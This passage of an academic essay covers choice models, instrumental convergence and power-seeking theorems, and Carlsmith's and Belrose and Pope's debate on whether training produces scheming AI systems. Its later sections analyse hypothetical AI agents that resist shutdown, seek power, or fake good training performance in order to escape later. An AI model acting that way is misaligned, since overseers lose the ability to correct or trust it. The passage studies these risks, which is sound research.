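In chi-square tests, the observed share differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction (χ² = 6.27, p < 0.05) but not from the similarity-weighted prediction (χ² = 0.72, p = 0.4). With only 37 people, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, so Bobu and colleagues also tested how closely they could show the data to match each prediction. They measured the distance between the observed and predicted pairs of left and right shares, which is about 1.4 times the difference in the share going left. The smallest margin at which they could establish agreement was 0.22 for the similarity-weighted model and 0.39 for the Boltzmann model. A margin of 0.22 still allows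 a difference of about 16 percentage points in the share going left.

The observed 41% lies between the two predictions, closer to the similarity-weighted one, and is the share expected if the three right paths together counted as 1.3 paths. The chi-square test also treats the 47.5% as exact, although it comes from only 40 people. Allowing for chance in both groups, the change in the odds differs from the Boltzmann prediction by about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual significance threshold. The 95% interval for the right side's effective number of paths is about 0.5 to 3.3. The evidence therefore favours some discount for near-copies, but the experiment is too small to determine its size.

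Neither model predicted that people would prefer one of the three right-hand paths to the other two. Bobu and colleagues suspect that a feature they had omitted, such as distance from the obstacle, explains this preference.

### Weighting paths by similarity

The general version of their model applies to any collection of paths. Let φ(ξ) be the list of features of path ξ and R(ξ) its reward. Then

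P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / D(ξ), where D(ξ) = Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

D adds up the similarity of ξ to every available path, including itself. (For a continuum of paths, the sum becomes an integral.) Bobu and colleagues measure similarity with a bell curve:

s(ξ, ξ′) = exp(−‖φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′)‖² / 2σ²)

up to a constant that cancels. The observer therefore has to supply two things that the Boltzmann model doesn't need, a way to measure how far apart two paths are and a *bandwidth* σ, which sets how quickly similarity fades with distance.

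The bandwidth can matter as much as the choice of model. Suppose all four paths are equally good, the three right paths are one unit apart in a single feature, and the left path is 20 units from the nearest of them.

| Bandwidth σ | Probability of going left |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.25 |

With a very small bandwidth, no two paths count as similar, and with a very large one, all of them do, including left and right. Either way, the weights are equal and the model reduces to the Boltzmann model. Bobu and colleagues choose the bandwidth σ automatically, by making a sample of paths as probable as possible under the density that the bell curves imply. This works only if the calculation leaves out each path's similarity to itself, since otherwise the best bandwidth is zero. The automatic choice depends on how the possible paths are spread out, not on which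 differences people notice. The experiment didn't test this choice, because Bobu and colleagues set D to 1 on the left and 3 on the right for that prediction.

Transport researchers have a correction of their own, the *path size logit*, which *Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC* (2026) applies to cyclists. It multiplies the exponential of a route's reward by

PS = Σ (Lₐ/L) × (1/Nₐ)

where L is the length of the route, Lₐ the length of each road link in it, and Nₐ the number of listed routes that use the link. If the three right paths share half their length, each has a path size of 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 = 2/3, and the probability of going left is 1/3. This needs no bandwidth, but it counts only shared ground, so two parallel paths a metre apart are as different as left and right. Some researchers still use the plain logit. *Do Railway Commuters Exhibit Consistent Route Choice Rationality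 Across Different Contexts* (2025) acknowledges the problem of overlapping routes in Tokyo but leaves a full path-size correction for later.

### From the walk back to the goal

The same weights affect what an observer infers. Suppose a walker's goal is either sun or shade, and a path of the preferred kind is worth 2 units more than a path of the other kind. The left path is sunny and the three right paths are shady. The observer gives each goal a prior probability of 1/2 and then watches one walk.

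| Path taken | Goal it supports | Posterior, every path counted | Posterior, right paths weighted by 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Sun | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| One of the right paths | Shade | 0.77 | 0.88 |

If walkers treat the paths on the right as one option, an observer who counts every path infers too much from a left turn and too little from a right turn. This happens because the normaliser Z is larger for a walker who likes shade, since three paths would please that walker. If the observer's prior probability for shade were 1/5, seeing a walk on the right would raise it to 0.45. A colleague with the same prior who saw the same walk, but counted the right paths as one, would reach 0.65, so the two would disagree about which goal is more likely.

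Watching more walkers does not correct this. The influence of a prior usually fades as behaviour accumulates, but an error in the list of options affects every likelihood. Suppose the walkers don't care which side they take and half go left. An observer who counts four paths can explain that only by concluding that the left path is worth log 3 ≈ 1.1 units more. If she fitted the Boltzmann model to the experimental group of Bobu and colleagues, she would infer that the left is worth 0.7 units more, whereas the control group's choices imply a slight preference for the right.

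Bobu and colleagues measured the effect on inference in a simulation. Simulated people showed a robot how to cross a grid containing two objects, and the robot had to infer whether they wanted to stay close to each object or keep away from it. They generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from the Boltzmann model and 1,200 from their own similarity-weighted model, then analysed every set with both models. Each model gave significantly more probability to the true preference when it had also generated the demonstrations. The advantage of the similarity-weighted model therefore depends on whether real people resemble it, which the simulation can't show.

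They also hid from the robot two features that affected which paths the simulated people treated as similar. Their model still did better than the Boltzmann model, but they take this result "with a grain of salt". If a hidden feature made every path look different to the person, that person would behave almost as the Boltzmann model predicts.

In a further test, twelve people guided a robot arm with seven joints as it carried a coffee mug. Depending on the task, they had to keep it close to the table, away from a laptop or away from their own bodies. Such an arm can make too many movements to list, so the robot compares each demonstration with a random sample of them, and the number of near-copies depends on the sample. Bobu and colleagues drew ten samples of each size and checked how much the inferred preferences varied between them. For single demonstrations in the laptop task, their model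 gave more consistent answers than the Boltzmann model with samples of 10, 30 or 100 movements, but there was no detectable difference with 300 or 1,000. When they pooled the demonstrations of all twelve people, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. They attribute this to the extra influence the Boltzmann model gives to demonstrations with few near-copies, because a larger set of demonstrations nearly always contains some of these. They could measure only consistency, not accuracy, because they didn't know the participants' true preferences.

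### Near-copies among chatbot answers

More recent evidence comes from chatbot training, in which developers often fit a reward function to people's comparisons of pairs of answers written by language models, then train a chatbot to score well on it. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that adding a near-copy of one answer to the comparisons can noticeably change the rewards that the standard method infers. In their illustration, a language model played three types of people judging descriptions of Paris. When they added near-copies of some descriptions, the topic with the highest average reward changed from romance to art.

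The problem here arises because people disagree. It can't come from the menu, since each comparison involves only two answers. If everyone had the same reward function and followed the Boltzmann model, enough comparisons would recover that function whatever the mix of answers. When people disagree, one reward function has to compromise between them, and the compromise depends on which answers are common in the data. Procaccia and colleagues weight each answer by the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Like Bobu and colleagues, they need a measure of distance, and they also have to define the space of possible answers.

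Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested Luce's axiom directly. Four language models acted as judges and chose the best of two or three anonymous answers to each of 200 prompts, making 138,400 judgements. The test compares two menus that both contain an answer A and an unrelated answer T. When the third answer came from a close relative of the model that wrote A, instead of from an unrelated model, the log odds of T over A rose by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). The related model's answer therefore took votes disproportionately from A. The effect was about a seventh of what Debreu's buses would produce, since a perfect duplicate would raise the log odds by log 2 ≈ 0.69 if all three answers were equally good.

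Even that may arise partly because related models tend to do well on the same prompts, which can shift the pooled odds even if every single choice obeys Luce's axiom. When Bakshi and colleagues compared choices within each prompt, the average shift fell to 0.03 and its interval included zero, although two of the four judges still showed a clear effect. In data from 1,396 people who had rated two to four chatbot answers on one screen, they found a clear shift for only one pair of related models, two versions of Anthropic's Claude.

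Their largest dataset, 1.8 million votes from the website Chatbot Arena, shows a different failure. Visitors compare two anonymous answers at a time, and the site's ranking gives each model a single score, as the Boltzmann model does. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive contests against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied it would win 60.3%. Across the dataset, when two versions of the same model competed, the log odds of winning were 1.37 times what the scores predicted. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ, so a small advantage stands out.

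The similarity weights of Bobu and colleagues can't reproduce this. Similarity is symmetric, so with only two options D is the same for both and cancels, leaving the Boltzmann odds. The *nested logit*, an older model from economics, allows for both effects. It puts similar options in a group with a dissimilarity τ between 0 and 1. A group of n equally good options then counts as n^τ options, and a difference in reward between two members counts 1/τ times as much. The 41% of walkers who went left correspond to a τ of about 0.26. Seven of the eight values of τ that Bakshi and colleagues estimated from three-answer menus were below 1, but at 0.85, for example, two near-copies would still count as 1.8 answers. For three of the four judges, the same value also didn't suit both kinds of menu, because the values fitted to two-answer menus predicted the three-answer menus worse than Luce's rule did.

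## A superintelligent agent with unknown desires

The observers of the taxis and the walkers could list what a driver or a walker might want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has considered a machine far more intelligent than any human, for which nobody has such a list. According to his *orthogonality thesis*, high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so the machine might want only to compute digits of π or to make paperclips. Bostrom argued in 2012 that we could still predict some of its behaviour because, whatever it wants, it is more likely to succeed if it survives, keeps its present goals, improves its own thinking, develops technology and acquires resources. Later writers often summarise this list as power. The claim that very different goals call for the same means is called the *instrumental convergence thesis*.

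Gallow proves in *Instrumental Divergence* that whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many sets of desires favour one and infinitely many favour the other. The claim that most goals favour survival therefore means little unless we specify how probable different goals are.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three versions of the thesis: that power would help most agents achieve their goals, that most agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the last supports the fear of catastrophe. Thorstad notes that money would help him achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne likewise point out that a state can seek power without obliterating its rivals,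 since it may care at least modestly about their people.

### Counting swapped rewards

The best-known attempt to make the thesis exact comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves between the states of a known environment and maximises its discounted total reward. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

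Here V*(s) is the total reward that the best policy earns from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward of s itself, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front converts the total into a per-step average. E is the expectation over a prior on reward functions, so power is the average success of an agent that starts in s with a goal drawn from that prior.

Suppose each state's reward is independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues call this the maximum-entropy distribution, and it is the same as the box prior that Ramachandran and Amir recommended, except for its bounds. An agent that is off stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws.

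A different prior can reverse the order. If the agent is certain to be rewarded for being off and for nothing else, the off state has the most power. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and avoid choosing a single prior. They start from any prior and form the family of priors produced by *permutations*, which swap rewards between states. If the options available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, at least as many members of the family give the first state more power than the second as give it less. They prove a similar result about which actions are optimal. An agent that is off has no options left, so most members of the family favour staying on.

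Suppose an agent must settle in one of ten states, one of which is being off. It gets a reward of 1 for being off and 0 for anything else. Swapping the reward for being off with the reward for each other state gives ten reward functions, counting the original, and the agent stays on under nine of them. That count is correct even if an observer knows that this agent wants to be off. To turn "nine out of ten" into a probability of 0.9, the observer has to treat all ten reward functions as equally likely. A *symmetric prior* does this because it gives equal probability to reward functions that differ only in which outcomes have which utilities. The prediction that an unknown agent will probably resist shutdown needs a symmetric prior, although the theorem doesn't.

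One of Thorstad's five objections in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) is that an agent maximises the reward it has, and what it would have done with a permuted reward doesn't influence it. Counting permutations therefore matters only if the designers could just as easily have produced the permuted rewards, which Thorstad thinks needs an argument. He compares the agent to a person who can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most permutations of the correct moral values rank one of the other three acts above helping, but that is no reason to expect a moderately decent person to harm her.

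He also objects that the theorems concern keeping options open, not disempowering people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones, but it would still take a further argument to show that a tendency to keep options open threatens humanity.

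### One off state or ninety

Thorstad's most damaging example concerns how the observer divides up the outcomes. He replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, its options include a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it.

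Suppose the agent can settle in one of nine working states or be off, and that every state's reward is again independent and uniform. The probability that being off is best depends on how the observer describes it:

| Being off is | Probability that it is best |
|---|---|
| one state | 0.10 |
| 90 states among which the agent can choose | 0.91 |
| 90 equally likely states among which it cannot choose | 0.002 |

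The last row describes an ordinary shutdown but also lists what might happen in the world afterwards. If shut down, the agent would get the average of 90 rewards, which is nearly always close to 1/2, and at least one of the nine working states is almost certain to be better. So splitting an outcome makes it more attractive if the agent can choose among the parts, and less attractive if it can't.

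Thorstad thinks a defender of the theorems has two replies. The first is that a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, so having ninety of them hardly matters. He finds this plausible, but it gives up counting states regardless of what they contain, and the theorems' conclusion about shutdown depends on counting them that way. The second is to accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could make an agent safe by telling it about Dreamland.

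The first reply is better, and it doesn't necessarily imply that the agent would accept shutdown, because an agent may value many working states differently even if it regards all the dreams as alike. But the defender then has to say which states an agent would probably distinguish, and a symmetric prior doesn't provide that information.

### Gallow's random desires

Gallow avoids permutations and puts a prior directly on the agent's desires. A *world* is a complete way that history might go, and the agent's desires give each world a utility. Gallow calls desires "sampled randomly" if the prior meets three conditions:

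- **Equal means:** the expected utility of every world is the same number, μ.
- **Symmetry:** a world's utility is as likely to be at least x above μ as at least x below it.
- **Independence:** learning the utility of some worlds tells the observer nothing about the utility of the others.

Gallow's conditions require each world's utility to be spread symmetrically around its mean, but they allow one world's utility to vary more than another's. A prior can therefore satisfy them without being a symmetric prior, which is one that doesn't change when worlds swap utilities.

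Gallow proves that for any two acts, however strange, the agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second. Every set of desires has an equally probable reverse, in which a world 3 units above μ is instead 3 units below. An act's expected utility is a weighted average of the utilities of worlds, so an agent who prefers A to B under the original desires would prefer B to A under the reversed ones.

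This depends on agents that are easily pleased being as common as agents that are hard to please. Suppose instead that each world independently satisfies the agent with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it dissatisfied. Given a choice between one world for sure and a coin flip between two others, 17% of agents prefer the sure world, 10% prefer the flip, and the rest are indifferent. Every world still has the same mean utility, but the prior is no longer symmetric around that mean.

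With three or more options, one can be more likely than another to be the best even if, in every pair, each option is equally likely to be the better one. Gallow finds three such biases, each of which makes some choices more likely than they would be if probability were divided equally among the options.

The agent tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance. If the utilities of worlds are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the observer's uncertainty about the expected utility of act A has standard deviation

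σ × √(Σ P_A(W)²)

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if the agent performs A. Spreading an act over many worlds averages their utilities and makes an extreme total less likely. Suppose the agent can choose one certain world or either of two coin flips between other worlds. The certain world is best with probability 0.37 and each coin flip with probability 0.32. The certain world is also the likeliest to be the worst.

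The agent also tends to keep its present desires. Suppose it can choose between prizes a and b with its present desires, or first adopt new ones that would make it choose a. It then compares the better of two worlds with a third. If all three utilities have the same distribution, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's result doesn't depend on such a requirement, since it concerns only how often an agent with random desires would prefer to keep them.

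Finally, the agent favours choices that lead to further choices, just as the robot in the warehouse was more likely to turn towards two bays than towards one.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. An agent may be unable to predict what it would do after improving its own mind, so self-improvement may leave more to chance. A preference for having further choices may put survival at risk. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so a randomly sampled agent tends to play.

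### How much a world contains

The results also depend on how much detail the description of a world includes. Gallow calls worlds "small" if at least one of them could result from two different acts, and "grand" if they are described in enough detail that no two acts could lead to the same one.

Suppose an agent can take any of three prizes for certain or accept a random draw among them. If worlds differ only in which prize the agent gets, the draw can never be better than taking its favourite. If worlds also differ in how the agent got the prize, the draw can be best, because the agent might like surprises. It is best with probability 0.19 if the utilities of all these worlds are independent and normally distributed. Gallow prefers these more detailed "grand worlds" because a real agent might care about what it does as well as what results. In a grand-world decision with n acts, each act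 is best with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

Adding irrelevant detail also changes the predictions. Suppose three acts each lead to one certain world, and each is best with probability 1/3. The observer then notices that one of them leads to a factory whose paint could be any of 100 equally likely colours. Suppose she treats the 100 versions as separate worlds with independent utilities, as if the agent cared as much about the paint as about whether the factory exists. The standard deviation of that act's expected utility then falls to a tenth of its former value, and the probability that the act is best falls to about 1/4. If she also listed 100 colours for each of the other two acts, all three probabilities would return to 1/3.

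The obvious objection to independence is that similar worlds should have similar utilities. An agent that likes a world with 1,000 paperclips probably also likes one with 1,001. Under independence, we would learn nothing about the agent's utility for the second world from finding out that it likes the first.

Dropping independence doesn't have to affect the result about pairs. The reversal argument works for any prior that makes each set of desires as probable as its reverse, even if neighbouring worlds always have nearly equal utilities. A more serious objection is that comparing pairs of complete plans doesn't test the convergence thesis, which concerns whether the best plan is likely to begin by gaining power. The two plans in every pair can be equally likely to be the better one even if nearly every agent begins in the same way.

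For example, an agent might have two moves to turn a dial that starts at 0. It can turn the dial up or down by 1 with each move. Or it can use the first move to fit a motor, which lets it turn the dial up or down by 3 with the second. The dial can end at −3, −2, 0, 2 or 3.

| The agent's desires | Probability that it fits the motor |
|---|---|
| Independent utility for each of the six plans | 0.33 |
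| Independent utility for each of the five final numbers | 0.40 |
| The number as high as possible, or as low as possible, with equal probability | 1 |
| The number as close as possible to a target from −3 to 3 | 0.29 |
| The number as close as possible to a target from −30 to 30 | 0.92 |

(In the last two rows, every whole-number target is equally likely.)

In the third row, the agent always fits the motor, but it is still equally likely to prefer either of two plans: turning the dial up twice, or fitting the motor and then turning the dial up. It prefers the plan with the motor if it wants a high number and the two ordinary turns if it wants a low one. So the fact that the two plans are equally likely to be preferred doesn't show that agents are unlikely to seek power.

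The last two rows show that valuing neighbouring numbers similarly doesn't by itself determine whether the agent wants the motor either. In both rows, the agent has such values but usually wants the motor only if its target is likely to be out of reach without it. (These two priors also drop the assumption of equal means, because numbers near 0 are closer to the targets on average.) Supporters of the convergence thesis tend to imagine agents with very ambitious goals, for which more resources are always useful. That may be right for some machines, but it is an assumption about what they want.

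### What a symmetric prior can predict

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes less about the distribution of utilities than Gallow does. The agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events with at least three possible outcomes. It assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and maximises expected utility. Tarsney requires the prior to be *symmetric*, so that swapping utilities between outcomes leaves it unchanged, and *regular*, so that it doesn't rule out any region of utility functions with positive volume. The prior must also give probability zero to valuing every outcome equally, since an agent that did so would in effect have no goals. The utilities needn't be independent or uniform.

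Tarsney calls a probability distribution over outcomes a *lottery*. A position in the tree gives the agent more power if it lets the agent choose from a wider range of lotteries. That idea can be made exact in several ways, and Tarsney proves how an agent with random goals would choose under each:

| A position gives more power than another if | When offered both, the agent |
|---|---|
| its lotteries include all the other's and more | is more likely to take it |
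| the other's lotteries all lie strictly inside its own range | takes it with probability 1 |
| its lotteries include a relabelled copy of the other's and more | is at least as likely to take it |
| a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries lies strictly inside its own range | is more likely to take it |

The second row holds because an agent that can adjust the probabilities slightly in any direction can always move some from a worse outcome to a better one. The third row doesn't guarantee a strict preference. Suppose one branch gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and the other lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The second branch contains a copy of the first with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, plus an extra lottery. Even so, an agent that prefers outcome 1 takes the first branch and one that prefers outcome 2 takes the second, so each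 branch has probability 1/2.

These results give Bostrom some support. If a surviving agent could always get whatever its death would have led to by doing nothing, then surviving offers every lottery that dying does. Free information also never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns. But the survival argument assumes that dying and living idly can lead to the same outcome. In Gallow's grand worlds they can't, so neither option offers all the lotteries that the other does. Tarsney grants that if agents may have preferences about their own actions, such as an aversion to seeking power, no goal is guaranteed to attract them.

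In most real choices, each branch allows something that the other does not. Tarsney proves that no single complete ranking by power predicts which branch a random agent would probably take under every prior that meets the three conditions.

An example with ten outcomes illustrates the proof. In branch one, the agent can remove one outcome, which leaves each of the other nine with a probability of 1/9. In branch two, the agent can raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, which leaves each of the other nine with a probability of 1/12.

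| Agent | Branch one | Branch two |
|---|---|---|
| Content with all but one outcome (utility 1 for nine, 0 for one) | 1 | 11/12 ≈ 0.917 |
| Wants a single outcome (utility 1 for one, 0 for nine) | 1/9 ≈ 0.111 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

The contented agent removes the outcome it dislikes and takes branch one. The agent that wants a single outcome raises the probability of that outcome and takes branch two.

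A prior that contains only contented agents, with each outcome equally likely to be the one they dislike, is symmetric and predicts branch one with certainty. A prior that contains only agents with a single desired outcome is also symmetric, but it predicts branch two with certainty. Neither prior is regular, but spreading a tiny amount of probability over all other utility functions makes both regular and barely changes their predictions. Whichever branch a ranking puts first, the agent is very likely to take the other under one of these priors. If it ranks them equally, both priors contradict it.

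For the agents in between, let S be the sum of the ten utilities, m the smallest and M the largest. Branch one is worth (S − m)/9 and branch two is worth (S + 2M)/12. Branch one is therefore better exactly when the average utility, S/10, is greater than 0.4m + 0.6M, which is 60% of the way from the worst outcome to the best. Symmetry does not determine where the average usually lies.

### Two evenly spread priors

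Tarsney's proof uses extreme priors. The following calculation, which is not Tarsney's, tests whether two more ordinary priors give similar results. Both treat the ten utilities as independent. Under the first, each utility is uniform between 0 and 1. Under the second, each is the fourth root of such a uniform variable, which makes most outcomes fairly good.

| Prior for each utility | Mean value of branch one | Mean value of branch two | Probability that the agent takes branch two |
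|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.89 |
| Fourth root of a uniform variable | 0.833 | 0.829 | about 0.4 |

Under the uniform prior, the ten utilities have an expected sum of 5, an expected minimum of 1/11 and an expected maximum of 10/11. Under the other prior, these are 8, 0.502 and 0.976. Putting these values into the two formulas gives the means in the table.

Branch one now has the higher mean instead of branch two. Both priors are symmetric, regular, maximum entropy priors with no constraints. They differ only in whether the base measure is flat in the utility or in its fourth power, just as the assistant's priors differed in whether they were flat in dollars per hour or hours per dollar.

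Whether the difference matters depends on the decision. Someone choosing a branch on the agent's behalf would choose differently under the two priors, but the agent would lose little on average from a wrong choice, 0.023 if the uniform prior is correct and 0.004 if the other is. The difference matters more to someone who can guard only one branch, because the probability that the agent takes branch two falls from 0.89 to about 0.4.

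### The price of absolute power

Tarsney thinks convergence arguments are more informative about agents that could gain *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever its goals, an agent that maximises expected utility can do no better than to have absolute power. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries changes expected utility only slightly. An agent with many powerful rivals has no prospect of gaining this much power, and seeking power may require it to give up other things it wants.

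Tarsney thinks the most interesting calculation would be the probability that an agent seeks power when its chance of success is limited and failure is costly, but that requires a well-motivated prior. The example with ten outcomes shows how much the answer can vary with what the agent wants. Suppose the agent can either accept branch two or try for absolute power, and gets its worst outcome if it fails. An agent that wants a single outcome would accept up to a 75% risk of failure. Agents with independent uniform utilities would accept 42% on average, and an agent content with all but one outcome would accept only 8%. If the alternative were branch one, that last agent would accept no risk, because it could already avoid the only outcome it dislikes.

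## The goals of a trained AI system

Gallow and Tarsney study agents with randomly drawn desires. An AI system's goals are instead shaped by training, which selects against any goal that makes the system perform badly. A prior over its goals can therefore concentrate on those that survive training. Many goals may survive, just as a million runs in the warehouse weren't enough to distinguish the bay reward from the turn reward.

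Most current AI systems are *neural networks*, long chains of simple calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called *weights*. Developers usually start with random weights and improve them with *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD). This method runs the network on a small batch of examples, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the result, and repeats with another batch.

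### Counting schemers

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks whether training could produce a *schemer*, a system that performs well in training as a way of gaining power later. He considers systems that pursue goals coherently and know that they are in training. Suppose the developers reward such a system for collecting gold coins during each training task. Four kinds of system would do well:

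- one that wants to collect coins during the task
- one that wants something that nearly always comes with the coins
- one that wants the reward itself
- a schemer, which wants something beyond the task and collects coins so that it will be in a position to get it

The first three need fairly specific goals, while a schemer could want almost anything, provided that scheming is a good way to get it. So "more" schemers than non-schemers perform well. According to the *strict counting argument*, this means that SGD will probably select a schemer, absent further information.

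Carlsmith explains this argument but doesn't endorse it. The argument treats every individual model as equally likely, although schemers as a class may differ from other models in ways that matter to SGD. He compares the problem to guessing where a man named Bob went for dinner. In a later version, Bob's town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. The probability that he ate Chinese food is 0.91 if every restaurant is equally likely, but 1/3 if every cuisine is. The observer of the courier had the same choice between counting shops and counting addresses.

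Carlsmith gives more weight to a *hazy counting argument*. There seem to be many ways for a system to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think that training won't select one. He calls this argument "unprincipled and informal", but says that it is the one that actually moves him. It doesn't yield a distribution, so it doesn't apply maximum entropy. He puts the probability of a schemer at about 25% for a somewhat better than human-level system that developers train by standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks. Equal weight on the four kinds of system would also give 25%, but that is a coincidence. Grouping the three non-schemers together would raise the figure to 50%.

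Carlsmith also warns that counting possible goals can ignore how strongly training selects among them. Almost every arrangement of car parts fails to be a car, yet factories build cars. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every non-schemer goal. If each step of SGD can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 well-directed steps could overcome those odds, and a large training run may take more than a million steps. But the steps have to remove schemers faster than non-schemers, and they won't if both kinds earn exactly the same reward. Carlsmith expects some difference in reward, because a schemer has to spend effort working out how to behave and looking for chances to escape.

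### The same argument about addition

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn. A network *overfits* when it gets its training examples right but does badly on new ones. To do well on new examples, a network must compute a fairly specific function. An overfitting network can give almost any answer outside the training set, so there are "more" networks that overfit.

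Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every problem has about 430 million digits. The network trains on 992 problems. If every function that gets those 992 right is equally probable, each remaining answer is correct with probability 1/19,999, and the network should solve about 5,000 of the rest, or 0.005%. In practice, such networks generalise to new problems, and wider networks, which can express more functions, usually generalise better.

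Neural networks can express functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. As evidence, Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately rewarded networks for failing on extra examples. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. In one illustration, ordinary SGD found a network with 98.5% accuracy on new examples, even though it was surrounded by networks with similar weights and below 53% accuracy.

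The example refutes a maximum entropy prior over functions, but not every way of counting. The prior makes learning impossible because it treats the answers to different problems as independent, so 992 correct sums provide no evidence about the next one. Independent utilities caused the same problem in the paperclip example.

### What explains what

Belrose and Pope argue that both counting arguments fail because they rely on the principle of indifference. Dice show each face equally often, they say, because people make them that way. The principle fails even for dice if we apply it to the angles at which they come to rest, since dice almost never balance on a corner. They also cite Bertrand's paradox and van Fraassen's cubes. They think their objection defeats the hazy argument too, and put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

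Rejecting indifference can't by itself justify a figure as low as 0.1%, because an observer who has no justified way of spreading her probability over goals can't justify that figure either. The estimate has to rest on evidence, and Belrose and Pope do offer some, though briefly. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when subtle cues suggest that it could escape.

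They also consider a restricted form of indifference, which the philosopher Michael Huemer proposes in *Paradox Lost*. Huemer argues that if one variable explains another, we should derive the initial probabilities of the second from those of the first, so we may apply indifference only to the more fundamental variable. In the warehouse, the robot's rewards explained its policy. Under Huemer's rule, the observer would therefore spread her probability evenly over rewards, which gives a left turn a probability of 1/3, rather than over policies, which gives it 1/2.

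This rule could rescue the argument about schemers while blocking the one about overfitting. If an AI system's goal explains its behaviour, the rule allows counting goals but not functions from inputs to outputs. Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's rule, and they argue that it wouldn't help anyway, because behaviour is more fundamental than goals. On their view, a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and people may then find it useful to describe the network as having a goal. They doubt that training would produce a separate "goal slot" whose contents could change while the rest of the system stayed the same, since maintaining such a general-purpose system takes a lot of resources.

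They add that even an explicit internal objective may be a poor guide to what a system does. In their example, a hospital's planning system generates many surgical plans with a language model and chooses the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick one in which staff keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. It would be unlikely to pick a plan to blackmail the hospital, because nothing in the classifier's training would give such a plan an extreme score.

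The example shows that a component called an "objective" needn't be the goal of the whole system, but it doesn't rule out systems whose goals explain their behaviour. Carlsmith points out that people have such goals. For example, someone buys a ticket to New York because she wants to go there. Belrose later said that the essay was not meant to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals.

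Even for those systems, Huemer's rule probably doesn't allow us to count goals. A system's starting weights, its training data and the way SGD changed the weights explain why it has the goal it has. If indifference applies anywhere, it applies to the starting weights, where researchers can test it.

### Was the guess about overfitting unreasonable?

Carlsmith replied that it may have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had trained these networks. Suppose we learn that Bob recently spent an afternoon playing golf in a city with 1,000 cinemas and 100 golf courses. Counting venues would have led us to expect a film instead. Carlsmith isn't sure that this mistake should much change our estimate of where Bob ate, and thinks the probability that he chose a Chinese restaurant should remain "hefty".

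We can check this with a simple model in which Bob picks either a venue at random from the full list or a category at random, and uses the same method for meals and outings. We start by treating the two methods as equally likely. Before we learn that Bob chose golf, the probability that he picks a Chinese restaurant is 0.62. Golf is 3.7 times as probable if he picks by category, so learning of it lowers that probability to 0.46. This is still substantial, as Carlsmith says, but the golf is stronger evidence than he suggests. Networks have also generalised on many tasks, which is like seeing many such outings. After ten, we would be almost certain that Bob doesn't pick from the full list of venues, and the probability of a Chinese restaurant would be close to 1/3. That figure would then depend entirely on how we divide restaurants into cuisines.

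Carlsmith's other reply is stronger. If networks avoid overfitting because SGD prefers models with some property X, then Belrose and Pope need to say what X is and show that schemers lack it. X can't just be consistent behavior across training examples and new ones, because a schemer pursues the same goal on both. Simplicity, the obvious candidate, may not rule out schemers either, because a schemer may have a simpler goal than a system that wants exactly what its developers reward. Until someone identifies X, networks' success at addition is little evidence about scheming.

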